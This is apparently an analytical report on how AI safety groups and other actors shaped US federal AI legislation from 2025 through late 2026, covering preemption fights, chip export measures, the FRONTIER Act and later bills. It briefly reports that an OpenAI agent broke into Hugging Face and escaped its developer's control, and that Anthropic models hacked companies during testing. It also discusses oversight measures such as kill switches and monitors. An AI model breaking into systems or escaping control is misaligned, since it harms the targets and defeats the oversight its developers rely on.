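The opposition was far weaker than the vote suggests. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky sided with the Democrats, which split the Senate 50–50, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave them a majority. Trump stayed silent, Cruz endorsed the amendment once he saw he had lost, and the other Republicans had no reason to defend a provision that was going to fail. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote for the moratorium, possibly by mistake, according to *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025).

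### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Blackburn made the deal on Sunday despite the governors' letter, the petitions and weeks of lobbying. Those may have made her an opponent in the first place, but something new must have changed her mind between Sunday and Monday evening. The legal analysis, the organisations' objections and the calls from Bannon and Davis all came in that period.

Safety groups have the best claim to the legal argument. ARI repeated it on Monday and named the ELVIS Act, as did the coalition of more than 130 groups that Encode and ARI helped to lead. Cantwell's staff copied a long passage from the lawyers' analysis into the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. This is a clear example of a legislative subsidy, because outsiders did the legal work overnight and an office that already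 agreed with them used it the next day.

But Blackburn was the one who needed persuading, and her statement does not make clear what persuaded her. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The legal analysis covers children and creators but not conservatives. Davis did mention conservatives when he told Nguyen why he objected, but a Republican senator might easily have added the word without his help.

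When Axios (2025) asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now wanted the whole provision removed. If the faulty clause had been her only worry, she could have asked Cruz to delete it. Her request suggests she had also lost faith in the deal, or had decided that it would hurt her standing too much with people she cared about. She was also short of time, since the Senate was already voting on amendments.

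Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, but Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Jason Van Beek, the chief lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, said events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. His account deserves some weight because his own organisation had lobbied against the moratorium and he could have claimed credit for its defeat.

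Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. That averages 90 contacts per senator, fewer than an office gets on an ordinary day. Who was calling probably mattered more than the number of calls, since these were the party's most loyal voters. Davis also says he urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of the argument. If Trump had publicly endorsed the compromise, as the industry hoped he would, some Republican opponents might have given way.

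Blackburn probably left the deal for both reasons. The lawyers gave her critics a specific, checkable reason to call the deal bad, and Bannon and Davis, whom she had reason to listen to, made it politically safer for her to leave. Davis could have learned of the flaw from the lawyers' analysis, which was ten hours old when he called Bannon, but he is also a lawyer and may have found it himself.

### How much credit safety groups deserve

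According to Transformer, Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the safety groups Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. Other reporters barely mention these groups. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits conservatives who distrust technology companies, and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* credits unions, state officials and advocates for children's privacy.

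The terms of the compromise indicate whose concerns counted. Cruz offered exemptions for children's safety and for performers because Blackburn wanted them. He offered no exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk, and she was prepared to vote for the moratorium without one. Transformer suspects that a moratorium covering only those laws would have passed. TechNet had asked for something very similar. If Republicans had followed its advice, musicians and children's groups would have had little reason to oppose the moratorium, and the safety groups would probably have lost.

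The safety groups did help hold together a coalition that agreed on little else, and they explained the flaw in the compromise within hours, when a slower response would have been useless. But state officials, unions and children's groups already opposed the moratorium, and one of their lawyers might have spotted the same clause on Monday. The moratorium could well have failed without the safety groups, and they probably could not have stopped it without their allies.

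Some of those allies suffered setbacks as a result. A technology lobbyist told Axios (2025) that Blackburn had damaged trust by abandoning her deal with Cruz and had stalled what momentum the Kids Online Safety Act had left. The lobbyist's clients may have welcomed that, but the claim is plausible because Cruz controlled which technology bills got a markup.

### The second attempt

By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption into the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump publicly demanded it the next day. The administration had also drafted an executive order against state AI laws, but Republicans in Congress persuaded the president to hold it back while they looked for a bill, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports.

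More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the plan to preempt state AI laws, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters. When the negotiators left preemption out in December, Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back". That may be true, but this decision is much harder to trace to outside groups than the Senate's vote in July, because the negotiations were private and no single member changed sides in public. The negotiators had also seen from the July vote how much trouble preemption could cause.

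Trump then signed an executive order that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funds depend on what those laws contain. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it gave the companies part of what Congress had twice refused them. Bills in 2026 proposed preemption again.

### The GAIN AI Act

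Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to get the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, into the same defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Supporters wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, but Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the act would push China to develop its own chips faster.

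Roger Wicker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the measure into his package of amendments, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Microsoft also backed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the conservative think tank American Compass wrote to the Senate asking it to keep the measure in the bill, and on 9 October the Senate passed the bill with the measure included. The letter may have helped protect the measure, but it cannot explain how the measure got into the bill, because it was already there when the groups wrote.

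Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, opposed the measure, as did the semiconductor industry's trade association. In September, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials asked Congress in November to reject it. The House's version had never included the measure, and the negotiators left it out of the final bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia, but the White House's opposition might have been enough without the company's lobbying.

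ARI therefore won one fight over the defence bill and lost the other within days. One simple explanation for both results, which gives neither ARI nor Nvidia much influence, is that negotiators dropped provisions that could delay a must-pass bill. Preemption had opponents in both parties, and the president's staff opposed the chip measure. The final act still had a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, so advocates could hope to pass a modest AI proposal that had no powerful opponents.

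## How the frontier AI bills of 2026 were shaped

Supporters of preemption tried again in 2026, and some now offered federal safety rules in exchange. In March the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws without creating a new AI regulator, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, led a bill that included preemption. Its supporters presented it as protection for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a list Lennett credits to Mike Davis. Blackburn had named three of those four groups when she abandoned the moratorium. She may well have been listening to Davis then, although Lennett does not say when he came up with the list.

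A House proposal is easier to trace because its sponsors published it in stages. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June and introduced a heavily revised bill in July. In November, Trahan alone published a summary of a further revision.

### The June draft

The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covered subjects from school lessons about AI to data centre cooling. Its main safety rules applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model. They would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and open their records to licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The draft would also have protected workers who report violations of federal AI law, partly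 closing the gap in whistleblower law that surprised the offices Green-Lowe met.

In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI and applied general laws, such as product liability law. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explained in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would in effect become national rules, which state attorneys general could help to enforce. Two other California laws would have lost some or all of their force. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires watermarks on AI-generated images, sound and video.

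Unions and consumer groups objected at once to the draft's preemption of state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of preemption, and two software industry groups among the draft's supporters. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called restricting the states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

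Members of both parties criticized the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the two lawyers who had found the flaw in Blackburn's 2025 compromise, wanted the sponsors to repair the draft rather than drop it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

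### From draft to bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, keeping only the draft's rules for frontier AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors split the draft into eleven bills because the full version would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act still went to two, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

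| Clause | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Overrides state laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Bars new state duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one |
| Audits | Licensed auditors for every large developer | Yearly audits for large developers, plus licensed assessors for the very largest | Keeps independent assessors, without binding federal safety standards |
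| Power to halt development | None in the sponsors' summary | Commerce Secretary can suspend work on a model for 45 or 90 days | Government can still block dangerous models |

The July preemption clause probably spared California's rules on training data and watermarks, but it still covered the subjects that AI safety groups cared about most. The bill barred "new" obligations, and Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, described it as taking precedence over new state laws, which might leave existing ones in force. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets and gives no expiry date for it. As in 2025, the first concessions on preemption mostly helped people whose concerns were different from those of the AI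 safety groups.

The audit rules became more detailed. A developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly check on whether it followed its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were good enough.

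Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To use invented numbers, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $100 billion. ControlAI could hardly accept that test, because it wants a limit that no company may cross.

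Assessors would have to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, which would determine whether a nonprofit such as METR could qualify. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power might escape the law.

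The Commerce Secretary would have a new power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

The sponsors left out the whistleblower protections. Obernolte had introduced a separate bill on that subject in 2025, and it had not had a markup by late November 2026.

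### Who asked for the changes

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act gave outsiders some of the credit for the bill. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving it. In *What They're Saying*, published five days later, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quoted praise from people at nine organisations, including Encode, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. The office said that seven weeks of feedback had narrowed the preemption clause and sharpened the rules on audits and reporting.

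Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it meaningfully better than the draft. These groups evidently got part of what they wanted. The claim that they helped is more credible than most claims of influence because the lawmakers themselves made it. But lawmakers like to appear to have consulted widely, and Trahan's office did not link any clause to a particular group.

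Roy's and Lieu's objections also gave the sponsors a reason to narrow preemption, regardless of what the experts advised. ARI and the AFL-CIO had opposed preemption altogether, and neither is among the nine organisations. Some of the nine still had requests. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, because companies would have had at least a year to publish their safety plans.

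Other changes came from state law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), had compared the June draft with the frontier laws of California and New York. Unlike those laws, the draft exempted every developer with less than $50 million in revenue, did not require the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and did not treat a model's deception of its own developer as a safety incident. By July the sponsors had changed all three points to match the state laws. Requiring a single incident made the bill narrower, so the changes were not simply a list of safety groups' requests. They do support the argument that advocates can influence Congress by first getting a state law passed.

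The dates make it doubtful that the halting power was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Tech Policy Press, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agent was responsible. Trahan's summary, which describes the power in full, also has 21 July in its file name. The sponsors had therefore probably settled on the power before they could connect the break-in with a frontier developer, though a date in a file name is not conclusive and they may have known more than the public did.

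Another possible cause is that the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted around the start of July. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised officials for using powers designed for other purposes against an AI company. The bill would allow federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure, which gives the company a hearing and an appeal. These protections fit the institute's complaint, but AI companies would want them too.

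### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

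The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which had just made news. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This is another sign that Lieu and Moran had most of the text ready before the attack.

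Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". But the bill was before a different committee, Homeland Security.

### The Senate talks and the September letter

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on a revived AI safety bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Five safety groups sent Senate leaders their joint letter on AI regulation on 16 September, so their minimum demands were public while senators were still negotiating.

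The talks made little visible progress. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the three senators' bill as far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the new Congress in January.

### Trahan's federal floor

Trahan changed the preemption clause again on 19 November, turning the federal rules from a ceiling into a floor. If federal law required an audit every year, for example, a state could still require one every six months, but a state law requiring one only every two years would be preempted. That example involves a single difference, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a law that differs in several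 ways is more protective.

ARI and the unions had defended the states' authority since June, and the September letter explicitly asked for federal standards to be a floor. Yet Trahan's public version did not change until two months after the letter, 16 days after Democrats won control of the next Congress. On 9 November Lieu said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, and on 18 November House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking leadership post.

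The election is therefore the most likely reason for the timing. In July Trahan needed Republican support to get a bill through a Republican House, and Obernolte probably joined her mainly to get a single national standard. From January she would need fellow Democrats more. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, though the two are still talking. The safety groups and unions had kept demanding a floor, but many Democrats already agreed, and the groups could not get it into the bill until those Democrats had more power.

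### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in the weeks after the election. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day as Trahan's revision and released a discussion draft soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

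Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the two with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Set against the September letter, they look like this:

| Request in the letter | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government safety standards | No | Government approval before release | Yes |
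| Compulsory independent audits | Yes | Yes | Government evaluators work inside the companies |
| States may set stronger rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This table is weak evidence that the safety groups' letter caused anything, though the groups could reasonably be pleased with what it shows. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing in 2023. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large AI developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. These ideas had so many supporters that they could have ended up in a bill in several ways.

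One much less common provision of the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

One possible source of the speed limit is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower progress on 12 September. On 30 November he published a more detailed outline for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That was too late to explain the SAFE AI outline of 19 November, and probably too late to change the draft much. Safety groups had also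 worried about automated research, and in August ARI had asked for the government to be told how far companies had automated theirs.

Nobody has publicly identified the bill's outside advisers. Beyer said he was still seeking advice from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so an advocate with a specific objection could still influence the text.

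In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalls spending four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, and hearing about threats to humanity's existence. He singles out independent monitors inside AI companies as a promising suggestion and wants a law to require them everywhere. His account fits the idea that years of conversations prepare a legislator to act after a shock, but he mentions companies alongside researchers and names no advocacy group.

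### The events of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agent broke into Hugging Face, and Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
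| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 9 September | Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announce a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agree |
| By 16 September | A researcher leaves Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone within a decade |
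| 16 September | Five safety groups write to Senate leaders |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers |
| 19 November | Trahan adopts a federal floor, and the SAFE AI sponsors publish their outline |
| 3 December | Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |

Lawmakers introduced these bills in bursts, after the break-in, around the September warnings and after the election. If briefings had been the main cause, the bills would probably have come more steadily as the meetings accumulated. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escaped OpenAI system when she announced her support for the FRONTIER Act, though she had already supported the June draft.

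The break-in explains only part of what followed. It showed that a model could escape its developer's control, but it did not settle whether private assessors or government employees should test the next one. Lawmakers took those details from earlier drafts, state laws and the people advising them, so advocates had a better chance of influencing a bill's wording than its timing.

Public opinion changed too slowly to explain the bursts. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That gave lawmakers a reason to support regulation before the summer's incidents, but they can't tell from the polling which rules the public wants.

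The election changed who could pass a bill. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so some may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than rogue AI.

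### The White House, House leaders and industry

President Trump answered the September warnings by calling the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", but his administration has been more willing to act than that suggests. In July it was considering an independent body to vet models, and in December its AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely put the administration's existing approach to new models into law. If companies hire auditors by the deadline, safety groups will have part of what they asked Congress for without legislation.

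The outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that lawmakers could not rush AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to replace him in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs oppose the idea because they would lose control of the subject. If they prevail, advocates will have to deal with several chairs and their staffs.

Technology companies disagree about AI regulation. Amodei wants mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard to replace the states' rules. Its economist estimated that such preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly by raising tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*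 (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Trahan's office did not include the group among the organisations it quoted in favour of the July bill.

Members of Congress also pressured companies without passing a law. Josh Hawley was already pursuing his own investigation in September. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in both chambers about the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The scandal prompted a bipartisan push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. ARI had lobbied unsuccessfully for the GAIN AI Act's chip controls the year before, and it now has a better opportunity, mainly because of the scandal.

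### Where the bills stand

None of the three main bills had become law by 4 December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Trahan had not published the full text of her revision by 29 November. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. He is also drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would set a federal floor.

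Any bill that fails by then will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where it will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the July version imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass and that the president would sign. Trahan's November revision is closer to what the safety groups asked for but, unlike the SAFE AI Act, has no Republican sponsor. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act's other rules would not take effect until July 2028.
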